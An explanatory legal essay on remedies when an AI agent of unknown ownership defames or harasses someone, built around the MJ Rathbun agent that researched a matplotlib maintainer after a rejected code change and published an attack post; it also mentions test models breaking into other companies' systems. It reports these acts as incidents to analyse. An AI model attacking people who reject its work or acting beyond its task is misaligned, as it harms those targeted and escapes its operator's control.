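# Legal recourse when an AI agent of unknown ownership defames or harasses someone

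## The matplotlib case and the people behind an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model with tools and accounts that let it post, send email or submit code without a person approving each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts it and gives it instructions and accounts. An agent can look up a named person, write an attack on them and publish it under an invented name. The person attacked then has a familiar legal complaint, defamation or harassment, but nobody to bring it against because they don't know who the operator is.

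Some proposals for closing this gap would make the operator liable, others the website that carries the words or the company that developed the model. Still others would require every agent to be registered to an owner. Defenders of anonymous speech think several of these remedies would do too much harm. Nobody knows how common the problem is, so much of the argument relies on one well-documented case. As late as November 2026, Matias (2026), a researcher who studies online communities, was publicly asking whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents, and expected both accidental and deliberate harassment to spread.

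### The rejected code change

Scott Shambaugh is an engineer and a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a graph-drawing library for the Python programming language that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers review pull requests, which are changes that outsiders propose to the code. An account called crabby-rathbun submitted one through GitHub, the website that hosts the project's code. NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected* dates the submission to 10 February 2026. The account presented itself as "MJ Rathbun", a scientific coding specialist, and was open about being an AI agent.

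Shambaugh closed the request. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026), he explained that matplotlib requires a human who understands the change to take responsibility for any new code. He had also written up this task as an exercise for newcomers. The project later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to adopt from anyone.

The agent published a log of what it did next, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), which lists the commands it used. Under a line reading "Research the target", the agent used GitHub's command-line tool to pull Shambaugh's profile and past contributions. It found that he had made similar performance improvements himself, including a 25% speed-up, and compared this with its own 36% speed-up to accuse him of hypocrisy. It then wrote the post, uploaded it to GitHub Pages, a service that turns files on GitHub into a public website, and linked to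 it in a comment on the closed request. The log puts these last steps under the heading "Counterattack".

The post was about 1,100 words long. It described Shambaugh as insecure, threatened by automation and determined to protect "his little fiefdom", and accused him of prejudice. By his account, it also presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the web.

Shambaugh reconstructed the account's public activity using a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had sent him. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours straight, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack went up eight hours in. An apology followed on the Wednesday, beginning "I crossed a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer". The technology site The Register quoted the apology in a report that is also available as AI Incident Database's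 *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026). The Register found the attack gone and could not tell who had removed it, but Shambaugh later wrote that it had stayed up after the apology. A dead link may explain the difference, because the agent had stored copies of the post in two folders and had got the web address wrong once.

After apologising, the agent kept submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh asked whoever ran it to contact him, anonymously if they preferred, but for days nobody did.

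### The operator's account

Six days after the attack, someone came forward anonymously as the agent's operator. In a statement covered in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, they called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program that links a language model to tools, memory and a schedule. The operator put it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing.

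The operator supervised the agent very little. Shambaugh reported that the operator had told the agent to set its own reminders to check for mentions, find projects, write fixes and submit them, and to keep a blog so that the operator could read about the work. Most later messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published, and recalled reacting to the bad feedback only by saying "you should act more professional". In one sentence of the statement, read literally, the operator admits to telling the agent what to say, but the surrounding sentences make it much more likely that the word "not" was left out. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six more days.

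The statement came with the agent's instruction file, SOUL.md. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes how OpenClaw puts the text of such files into the model's prompt every time the agent wakes. This file opened by calling the agent important and a "scientific programming God!" Its instructions included "Have strong opinions", "Don't stand down", "Call things out" and "Champion Free Speech". Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it read: "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." A closing line invited the agent to rewrite the file as it learned about itself. OpenClaw's default version contains the same invitation.

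Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary all this was. People who want a model to misbehave usually use jailbreaks, which are elaborate prompts designed to get around its safety training. He found only a character description in plain English, with no sign of a jailbreak.

### Who wrote the post?

Shambaugh put numbers on three explanations.

Shambaugh put the probability at 75% that the agent wrote and published the post without the operator ordering, reviewing or approving it. The 59-hour stretch supports this, as do two researched posts of about a thousand words each, produced faster than a person could have written them. The prose read like machine writing, while the operator's statement had spelling mistakes, a wandering argument and curly apostrophes where the agent used straight ones. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which seems unlikely if a troll was controlling it.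 Even if the agent did act alone, Shambaugh left open where its combative instructions came from. The misspelt lines look human-written but others look machine-written, and the operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added to the file.

The second explanation, given a 20% probability, is that the operator directed the attack or watched it happen and approved. The operator could message the agent at any point in the 59 hours, stayed silent for six days, and then remained anonymous and offered only a half-hearted apology. Somebody also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading on the forum Hacker News. This would suggest a motive if the operator was responsible, but Shambaugh thinks opportunists more likely launched it.

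Shambaugh assigned the remaining 5% to the possibility that a person posed as an agent or prompted a chatbot by hand. No such attack had been publicly known before. He also cited a Tsinghua University estimate that humans pretending to be bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

The evidence for the 75% figure is weaker than its length suggests. Round-the-clock activity and machine-like prose are strong evidence against a human impostor, but they don't do much to show whether the operator sent one message during those 59 hours asking for the attack. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, wrote the day after the attack that the post looked like something an OpenClaw agent might produce unaided, but that prompting an agent to produce it would be trivial. The evidence separating the first two explanations is mostly the operator's word. Shambaugh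 thought the operator's statement was supported by its instruction file, which matched one the agent had posted separately, apart from several missing lines at the end. But the operator could upload to the same blog, so the two copies are hardly independent.

Outsiders can check only the GitHub activity. The operator's identity, the private messages, the models used and the history of the instruction file all rest on an anonymous statement. *Incident 1373*, the case's entry in the public AI Incident Database, still lists the deployer and the model as unknown. The agent's own remarks do not clarify who deployed it. In one comment, it argued that its operator bore little responsibility because the operator had given guidance only after the event, and it also described itself as its own deployer.

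Shambaugh thinks the exact split between operator and agent matters little to the public, since targeted harassment now takes little effort and is hard to trace either way. It would matter a good deal in court, because liability for defamation depends partly on what the defendant knew and intended.

### Defamation, harassment and the missing defendant

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. In the United States a claimant generally has to show four things:

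- The statement was false, was about the claimant, and was one of fact rather than opinion.
- The defendant published it, which in law means communicating it to at least one other person.
- The defendant was at fault, at minimum by taking too little care over whether it was true. Public figures have to prove more.
- It did harm, which the law presumes for some kinds of accusation.

Other countries arrange these elements differently. English law, for instance, leaves it to the defendant to prove that the statement was true.

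The MJ Rathbun post fits the definition less well than its fame suggests. It was clearly published, and there is some evidence of harm. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. This was an impression rather than a count, but it suggests that the post persuaded people. The first element is harder to establish because most of the text is speculation about motive ("It's insecurity, plain and simple"), which courts tend to treat as opinion.

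In February Shambaugh called the post defamatory, but by 9 March he had changed his mind. He told an actuaries' magazine that he did not consider it libelous, because the untrue parts were not seriously damaging and some of the damaging parts were technically true (Weiss, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*). The best-known case of an agent attacking a person may therefore involve no legal wrong. A post that invented a crime or an affair would give its target a stronger claim, and an agent could write one just as easily.

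Harassment concerns conduct more than content. Statutes vary, but most require repeated or threatening behaviour aimed at a particular person that would frighten or seriously distress them, and many also require intent. Truth is a defence to defamation but not to harassment, since a hundred accurate messages a day can still be harassment. The agent's one post and one comment linking to it, which contained no threat and were soon followed by an apology, would be hard to classify as harassment. A reader who commented under Shambaugh's last post described something closer to it. She said that about 300 bots, which she believed a stalker had programmed with her personal details, sent so many insults that she deleted a social media page. Nobody has checked her claim, but it describes the kind of sustained campaign that harassment law is meant to address, and agents make such campaigns cheap to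 run.

Whichever claim fits, the defendant must be a legal person, meaning a human being or a body, such as a company, that the law treats as a person. Software is neither, so it cannot be sued. It owns nothing from which to pay damages, and no court can summon it or punish it for ignoring an order. An agent also lacks a stable identity. Shambaugh told Weiss that an agent with a different core personality is in effect a different entity. Anyone can also copy or delete the files that make up an agent.

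So a claim has to target one of the people or companies involved with the agent. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes the "obvious responsibility question" as whether any of them can avoid liability by pointing to the agent's autonomy.

An incident in the same week showed that people are easier to hold accountable when they can be identified. The news site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Readers knew who was responsible, and within days the site had admitted the fabrication and retracted the article, and the reporter had apologised.

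### Who stands behind an agent, and what each party knows

Debate about AI liability usually assumes that a developer builds a system, a deployer puts it to use and a user directs it. Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that this description no longer fits systems assembled from several agents and providers. It does not fit MJ Rathbun well either, even though MJ Rathbun was a single agent. In practice, an injured person needs to know what each party could reveal about the operator.

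The operator knows who is responsible but may know very little about what the agent has published. The operator in the matplotlib case says this was true when the post went up.

A model provider is the company that runs the language model an agent calls over the internet. It keeps logs tied to a customer account, which normally includes payment details. Because OpenClaw sends the instruction file with each prompt, those logs could contain the agent's character description, its research on the victim and its drafts, for as long as the company retains them. If the agent rotates between providers, each company has only part of this record, and the one whose model wrote the attack may not know it.

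The developer of the agent software knows the least about any individual agent. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, created OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own machine. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* reports that it collected 80,000 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) within days in January 2026 and more than 260,000 by March. A developer who gives away code on that scale has no customer list. UNU's *The Lobster in the Machine* points out that anyone able to type a WhatsApp message could now run an agent, so the possible operators are not limited to programmers.

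The host is the website or service on which the words appear, here GitHub. It told The Register that its terms allow "machine accounts" with a valid email address if the account holder takes responsibility for what the account does. The Register noted that the terms do not say whether the holder must answer inquiries. Its reporter wrote to the Gmail address attached to the account and got no reply. Google, which runs Gmail, might know who opened the mailbox. Shambaugh told Weiss that the steps would be a subpoena to GitHub, then one to Google, and then "maybe you track them down".

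A search engine largely determines who reads the attack, but it has no information about the operator beyond what is on the page. A chatbot that searches the web has the same role. One of Shambaugh's first worries was that a future employer would ask ChatGPT to review his application and get back a summary of the agent's post.

Even complete records from all these companies might show that an account posted something at three in the morning without showing whether anyone decided to post it. Current logging systems are built on the assumption that an identifiable human carries out each online action, as participants observed at a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's report *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*.

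### Four situations that look the same from outside

In his first post, Shambaugh wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it in theory, but that in practice finding out whose computer it runs on "is impossible". (The AI Incident Database also has the full text, as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).) A month later, he described to Weiss a slow and uncertain route through subpoenas. That description is more accurate, because "unknown owner" covers several situations that call for different remedies.

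**A company knows who the operator is, but the victim needs a court order to find out.** The operator may, for example, have paid a model provider by card or opened the host account from a home connection, leaving records that can identify them even if they are anonymous to the public.

**No company knows who the operator is.** This can happen when the operator used a throwaway email address, a false name and an untraceable payment method. Each court order then produces a record that leads only to another record with no identifying information. Some services ask users for very little information. When Shambaugh wrote, Moltbook required only an unverified account on the social network X.

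**The model runs on the operator's own machine.** Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider, and in that case no provider has logs. The richest source of evidence is then missing, but the others remain because the agent still needs an account somewhere to publish. The host's records become the main lead, and no model company can cut the agent off.

**The operator has abandoned the agent.** OpenClaw wakes an agent at intervals even when nobody is talking to it, and the agent can carry on for as long as the machine stays on and any paid service keeps accepting its requests. The operator's name may be easy to find but of little immediate use, since the operator is not reading messages and may not know that anything has happened. Shambaugh allowed for this in his first appeal by asking people who were unsure whether the agent was theirs to check. If the operator can't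 be reached, it would be up to the host or the model provider to stop the posts quickly. AI Frontiers raises a more extreme possibility, an AI with no human principal that keeps itself running on poorly monitored machines.

These situations can overlap, and a victim cannot tell at first which one applies. For the first six days, MJ Rathbun looked like an abandoned agent. If the operator's statement is true, the case is closer to the first situation, because the agent had used models from several companies and GitHub had an email address for it. It is not publicly known whether any of these companies' records contain a real name. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and demographic but did not publish them because he did not want a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it was shut down. He also asked GitHub to keep the account up as a public record.

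## The view that the operator is liable under existing law

On one view, existing law already covers cases like MJ Rathbun's. An AI agent is a tool, and whoever sets it running is responsible for what it does, much as the owner of a machine is responsible for leaving it on unattended. The operator may be hard to find, but once found, they can't shift the blame to the software.

Recent statutes and rulings support this view, but mostly on whom a victim can sue. Liability for defamation or harassment also depends on what the defendant knew or intended, and an operator who never saw what the agent wrote may have known and intended very little.

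### The agent as a tool

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, by the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), sets out the theory behind this view. Many legal rules depend on what the person who caused the harm intended, and AI systems do not have intentions in the way people do. If courts looked for an intention in the software and found none, people could escape liability by delegating to it. Ayres and Balkin propose two methods from older law to prevent this. A court can ascribe an intention, as it already does when it treats someone who knew an injury was practically certain as having intended it. Or it can ignore intentions and judge the defendant's conduct by an objective standard, usually what a reasonable person would have done. Either way, liability falls on the people who design, deploy and use the software. They argue that, in general, nobody should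 get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one.

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after his flight. The airline argued that it wasn't liable because the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill to outlaw this defence, cited the case and found no example of the defence succeeding.

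The bill became law anyway and took effect on 1 January 2026, six weeks before the attack on Shambaugh. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". An operator uses AI, so if California law governed the case, MJ Rathbun's operator could not defend themselves by saying that the agent acted alone.

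The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow. Business groups had objected that an early version might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Senate amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified this, according to a later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316*. An operator therefore can't deny liability on the ground that the agent did it, but can still argue that nobody could have foreseen that the agent would do it, which is often the argument that matters in a negligence case. The claimant must still prove every element of the claim, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out.

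In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also treated an agent as a tool. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products off the store, and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read that word to mean a person. They concluded that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The user was therefore the one accessing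 Amazon's site, and the court lifted an order that had restricted Perplexity. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

By the same reasoning, the person accessing GitHub in the matplotlib case would be the operator, who provided the machine and the accounts. But the judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and expressly left tort claims undecided. Defamation is a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can sue. Comet's assistant also needed a user's direction, while MJ Rathbun started itself on a schedule. Ropes & Gray expects the distinction between tool and person to be challenged as agents become more autonomous. Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog where McCarthy wrote, commented that courts are still unsure who takes the legally significant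 actions online.

A rule that only people can act may leave no one liable. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other companies' systems. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, reports a general consensus that neither company is likely to have broken the hacking law, partly because the statute requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. He contrasts this with the case of Robert Morris, who was convicted after releasing a self-copying program in 1988 that disabled much of the early internet, even though he had not meant to cause the damage. Morris had chosen to release a program designed to enter other people's computers, whereas the operator of a coding agent has made no comparable choice about defaming anyone.

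### Fault when nobody wrote the words

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts that American defamation law once imposed strict liability, under which publishers were liable for damaging falsehoods however careful they had been. The Supreme Court changed this on free-speech grounds. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and the cases that followed it, public officials and public figures have had to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private individuals have generally had to prove at least negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974).

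Negligence is fairly easy to apply to an operator because a court compares the operator's conduct with what a careful person would have done, and the operator's private beliefs matter little. Lawyers interviewed by The Daily Record (2025) thought that publishing an unverified AI-generated statement about a private individual could be negligent, since people know these tools make mistakes.

Actual malice is much harder to apply, because an operator who hasn't read a post can't have doubted its truth. The standard requires the publisher to have known that a statement was false or to have recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court held that recklessness requires serious doubts about the truth, and that failing to investigate is not enough by itself.

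A claimant might try to use the agent's apparent state of mind instead. Rathbun's log includes the heading "Counterattack", the lesson "Research is weaponizable", and a plan to watch whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down". It would be striking evidence if a human had written it. A court willing to ascribe intentions to software could easily infer that the agent meant to hurt him. But it could not infer actual malice from these lines, because they show hostility and no sign that the agent doubted its accusations. The log is also weak evidence of how the post came about, because a model generated it after the event.

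*Sullivan* suggests that the knowledge must belong to a person. The newspaper had published an advertisement containing errors that it could have found by checking its own files. The Court held that having the information in its files did not mean the newspaper knew the advertisement was false, because the knowledge had to be in the minds of the people responsible for publishing it. By analogy, an operator does not know something merely because its agent has retrieved it.

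Scholars have proposed several ways to fill the gap. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose that courts use a list of factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Courts would then attribute that conduct to people without making the system a legal person. *Defamation by AI* proposes keeping the actual malice rule but applying it to the humans around the software. Deployers would face a negligence standard that varies with context, while end users would face an actual malice standard adjusted for the well-documented tendency of models to invent facts. Someone running an OpenClaw agent at home is both a deployer and an end user, so the standard would depend on which label a court chose.

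Ayres and Balkin go further and would replace knowledge and recklessness with a reasonableness standard whenever software acts. They argue that courts require proof of a guilty state of mind in speech cases because people who fear being sued will censor themselves, whereas software has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. But the operator would pay the damages, and the operator is a person who can be deterred from speaking. Ayres and Balkin partly allow for this. When a human prompts a model and publishes the result, they would apply the ordinary rules, but would count it as actual malice if the person set out to produce damaging material about a public figure whether or not it was true. When an AI agent does the prompting, they would use an approach modelled on product liability, which in their account mainly concerns the designers. MJ Rathbun's post falls into this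 second category if the operator's statement is true. Much of this claim would then be directed at the people who built the system, even though Ayres and Balkin's essay offers the best theory for holding the operator liable.

### Publisher, principal or supervisor

A claimant could describe the operator's role in three ways, and the description affects what they have to prove.

In American law, a person publishes a statement by intentionally or negligently communicating it to someone else. The operator of the AI agent MJ Rathbun had told it to "blog frequently", so it is reasonable to call the operator the publisher of whatever appeared on its blog.

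*Law Proofing the Future* summarises the work of Eugene Volokh, a law professor who argues that a company's errors can be defamatory whether a person made them in writing the text or in creating the technology that wrote it. The article also cites a case in which a telephone directory misprinted a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The directory company was liable for libel although nobody there had meant to insult the shop.

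*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which discusses English negligence law, gives the example of someone who tells an agent to send an email. That person can foresee that the agent will write the text and send it, and so might be responsible if the email is defamatory. The link to the eventual harm is weaker if the operator told the agent to blog about coding work. The operator could foresee posts, perhaps including some about rejected code, but would dispute having foreseen a researched attack on a named volunteer.

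The case for holding the operator liable as a publisher is stronger in countries where defamation doesn't require fault. According to Bennett Jones' *When AI Speaks for Itself*, a claimant in Canada has to show only that the words were defamatory, referred to the claimant and reached at least one other person. The claimant need not prove carelessness or intent, and a court might find that someone using an AI tool had "aided, assisted and advised" it in producing the defamatory words.

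The operator could be treated as the AI agent's principal. In law, a principal is someone on whose behalf an agent, traditionally a human representative, acts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the common-law rule that an agent's acts bind the principal when they fall within the authority the principal gave or appeared to give. An operator who answers an AI agent with "you respond, dont ask me" has given it very wide authority. A related rule makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. This rule would help a victim because the employer need not have done anything wrong.

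However, this route requires an agent in the legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it and incapable of being an agent. A human agent owes the principal loyalty and care, and the law can punish a breach. An AI agent cannot owe these duties, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that someone else, such as the deployer, has to bear them. Employer liability also normally requires that the employee committed a wrong. For defamation, that wrong includes the employee's own fault, and software has no mental state that could count as fault. Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does, but this route will depend on a proposed reform until courts adopt that presumption.

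**The operator as negligent supervisor.** The claimant argues that the operator supervised the agent negligently, through the instructions and permissions they gave it and their failure to check its work. *Acting with AI* (2026) applies this argument to a hypothetical "Reputational Attack Agent" that closely resembles MJ Rathbun. The operator authorises a general goal, and the agent responds to criticism of its work with a personal attack, which it publishes without human review. Under the paper's approach, the agent's "intent" is irrelevant. What matters is how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent, and whether the operator disregarded signs of trouble. A court would rely on configuration files, scheduled tasks, prompts and platform logs, many of which the operator would hold.

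This description fits a neglected agent best of the three, but a claimant who relies on it must still satisfy the rules of defamation. American courts generally apply those rules whenever the injury comes from damaging words, whatever the claim is called. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), for example, the Supreme Court stopped a public figure from using a claim for emotional distress to escape the actual malice rule. A senator attacked by someone's unsupervised agent would therefore probably lose if the only proof was of careless supervision, though a private individual could win with the same proof.

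Foreseeability is the other obstacle, though it should shrink with time. Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack like the one on him, so the operator in his case could plausibly claim not to have foreseen it. That claim is weaker for anyone who now gives an agent a combative personality and an unsupervised blog. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* predicts that negligence will become more relevant to users as the dangers become common knowledge, and adds that falling far below accepted industry practice could come to count as recklessness.

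### Once the operator knows about the post

An operator who learns of a defamatory post and leaves it online is more likely to be liable. American law has long held people responsible for defamatory material that others put on property they control, if they know about it and unreasonably fail to remove it. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California appeals court allowed a claim against the owners of a tavern where someone had written about a woman on the lavatory wall. Her husband had called to demand that the writing be removed, but the bartender had not yet removed it. An operator has far more control over an agent's blog than a tavern owner has over what customers write on the walls.

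An operator may know that a post exists without knowing that it is false. They learn little about its accuracy from a vague report of "negative feedback", but much more from a complaint that identifies the false sentences and gives the correct facts. An operator who leaves the post unchanged after such a complaint can hardly claim to have taken reasonable care.

Public figures gain less from sending such a complaint. Courts usually judge actual malice by what the publisher knew when the statement first appeared, and in *Sullivan* the newspaper's refusal to retract was not enough to prove it. A public figure would have to argue that the operator republished the post by keeping it up, or rely on new posts that the agent wrote after the warning. The first argument is hard to make because American courts usually treat a web page as published once, on the day it goes up. The time limit for suing,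 often one or two years, also starts that day, and an operator's silence does not normally restart it.

In the matplotlib case, there is some evidence that the operator knew early on of a problem with the agent's conduct. The operator says the advice to "act more professional" was a reply to the agent's reports of bad feedback, yet the operator left the agent running. The statement does not establish when the operator first read the attack, and a court would want the private messages to settle that.

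### Fact, opinion and the MJ Rathbun post

American law protects opinion, but an accusation doesn't become an opinion just because it starts with "I think". Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the test is whether a statement asserts or implies something that evidence could prove false. The agent's main accusations, from the attack and from the log it published on the same blog, divide as follows under this test.

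| Accusation | Fact or opinion | How it would probably fare |
|---|---|---|
| Shambaugh closed the request because an AI submitted it | Checkable fact | Largely true. The log quotes him as writing that the issue was "intended for human contributors" |
| He closed it with no technical review | Checkable fact | Apparently true when he closed it, though he had already benchmarked the idea himself |
| The project accepted his 25% speed-up and refused a 36% one | Checkable fact | The log's timings, 20.63 and 13.18 microseconds, do give 36%. Using this to prove hypocrisy is argument |
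| He acted from ego, insecurity and fear of AI | Opinion | Protected, as speculation about motive |
| He is prejudiced and discriminates | Usually opinion | Protected unless tied to a specific false event |
| Invented details presented as fact | Checkable fact | The only likely basis for a claim, if the details were damaging |

*When Words Become Legal Weapons* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026) discusses whether calling someone a racist is an allegation of fact or an opinion, a question close to the one raised by the agent's accusation of prejudice. American courts have often treated the word "racist" alone as opinion, but a claim that someone did a particular racist thing as an allegation of fact. The agent named a particular act, Shambaugh's closing of its request, but he really had closed it for the reason he gave.

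Shambaugh could argue that true statements created a false impression. The agent left out matplotlib's policy on human responsibility and the fact that he had reserved the task for beginners. Shambaugh later wrote that he had spent more time describing and testing the change than it would have taken to make it himself, which is strong evidence against the charge that he was protecting his own position. A reader who knew this would probably think better of him. But opinions are safest from defamation claims when the writer shows the facts behind them, and the agent pointed to a public contribution history that anyone could check. Shambaugh later concluded that the post was not libelous, and that seems right on what is publicly known.

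The operator might also argue that nobody should take an AI's accusations as fact. OpenAI used a similar argument successfully in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case in which ChatGPT gave a journalist an invented embezzlement claim. *AI One Year On* (Tedone, 2026) explains that the court found no reasonable reader in the journalist's position could have taken the text as fact, and that the claimant had proved neither negligence nor actual malice. The journalist had seen warnings about errors and already knew that ChatGPT made things up, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. Someone who follows a link to a blog post has less reason to doubt it, even if the author calls itself an AI, and many of the commenters Shambaugh counted believed the agent.

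Shambaugh would probably count as a private individual. He maintains very widely used software, but few of its users know his name, and he described himself as one of the "common people" now receiving the kind of attack once reserved for public figures. It is harder to decide whether he is a limited-purpose public figure, the *Gertz* category for someone who steps into a particular public controversy to influence its outcome. AI contributions to open-source software were already controversial in February 2026, but closing one request under an existing policy is routine work and hardly an attempt to lead that debate.

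His later articles and interviews should not change this. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), a senator mocked a scientist's publicly funded research and then argued that the resulting attention had made the scientist a public figure. The Supreme Court refused to let defendants create their own defence this way. If another agent attacked Shambaugh today over his views on AI agents, its operator would have a better argument that he is a public figure, because Shambaugh has since spoken on the subject many times.

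As a private individual, Shambaugh would need to prove only negligence, and the evidence for that is fairly good. The operator let a language model publish about real people without review, gave it a file full of instructions to be combative, and discouraged it from asking for guidance. Requiring approval for posts that name someone would have taken a few minutes a week. Shambaugh thought that if the operator wrote most of the instruction file, the attack was a predictable result of "negligence / apathy". If the agent rewrote the file itself, the operator could argue that the agent's personality had drifted unexpectedly. But the file contained both an invitation to make such edits and an instruction to report them, so drift was a known feature that a careful operator would have checked for.

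If Shambaugh proved only negligence, he would need evidence of real injury, such as a lost job or serious distress, to recover damages. On matters of public concern, the Supreme Court allows presumed damages only if the claimant proves actual malice. Shambaugh could realistically prove that if he had evidence that the operator ordered the post without caring whether it was true.

### Harassment and the operator's intent

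The attack on Shambaugh is a poor test of harassment law, so a hypothetical case is more useful. Suppose an operator tells an agent to keep contacting a maintainer until she reconsiders a rejected change. Over the weekend, the agent sends her 400 messages from several accounts. Most are insulting and a few sound like threats. The operator is away and reads none of them.

The federal stalking statute, 18 U.S.C. 2261A, covers people who use the internet to engage in a "course of conduct" that puts someone in reasonable fear of serious injury, or that causes or would reasonably be expected to cause substantial emotional distress. Two acts can be enough if they show a continuing purpose. The 400 messages would easily meet the requirement for number and probably the one for distress. But the defendant must also have intended to kill, injure, harass, or intimidate someone, or to place them under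 surveillance for one of those purposes. The operator in this example wanted a code change accepted and was careless about how. A prosecutor would probably fail to prove intent, unless the operator learned what was happening and let it continue, which a jury could take as evidence that the operator wanted it. Because the statute is criminal, the maintainer would also have to persuade a prosecutor to act.

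The few threatening messages raise a constitutional issue. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a man had sent a singer hundreds of Facebook messages over two years, creating new accounts when she blocked him. Colorado convicted him on the ground that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, but the Supreme Court held that this was not enough. The state also had to show that he was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would read his words as threats of violence. Ayres and Balkin summarise the ruling as requiring more than this, namely that the defendant subjectively understood the fear he was causing.

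An operator who has never thought about that risk has not consciously disregarded it, but one who saw the same agent threaten somebody the week before and restarted it unchanged might have. The reasonableness standard that Ayres and Balkin prefer would also cover the operator who never thought about the risk. *Counterman* makes that standard very difficult to apply in a prosecution for threats, because the defendant would be a person with the free-speech rights the Court was protecting.

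American victims can also ask a civil court for a restraining order. In California this requires a "knowing and willful course of conduct" directed at a specific person, so an operator who knew nothing about the agent's conduct could resist an order at first. Filing a request can still help the victim if the operator is known, because the court papers would tell the operator what the agent was doing. The operator would then find it much harder to claim ignorance of any later messages.

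English law is more favourable to the maintainer. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 forbids a course of conduct that amounts to harassment if the person responsible knows or "ought to know" that it does. A person ought to know this if a reasonable person with the same information would think the conduct was harassment. Conduct towards one person must occur on at least two occasions, and courts require it to be seriously oppressive rather than just irritating. The victim can sue for damages, including for anxiety, and ask for an injunction.

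The Court of Appeal has applied the Act to automated messages. In *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), the company kept sending bills and threatening letters to a woman who was no longer its customer, despite her repeated complaints. British Gas argued that she should have taken the letters less seriously because a computer had generated them. The judges refused to dismiss her claim, pointing out that people had programmed the computer and entered the data, and that a person had to read what it sent.

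Ferguson's complaints gave British Gas information from which a reasonable person would have recognised the problem. The operator in the weekend example reads nothing and has only the original instruction. Because the test refers to "the same information", not looking could help the defence. A court might answer that anyone who tells software to keep contacting a stranger until she agrees ought to expect harassment, but it would be harder to say that of a less pointed instruction, such as "follow up on rejected changes". The operator could also argue that a person does not "pursue" conduct they know nothing about, a point no English court appears to have decided for AI agents. Both defences would be weak after one clear complaint from the maintainer. The operator would then probably lose under the 1997 Act but still have a defence under the American statutes.

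Courts have so far had easier cases. In 2025 James Florence, a Massachusetts man, agreed to plead guilty to federal cyberstalking charges over a years-long campaign. He had set up chatbots to impersonate a university professor, given them her personal details and home address, and used them to invite strangers to her house. Florence had chosen his victim and configured the chatbots to target her, so his intent was clear despite the automation. No court in either country seems to have decided a case about an operator whose AI agent harassed someone through the operator's carelessness alone.

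## The view that the website hosting the post should answer

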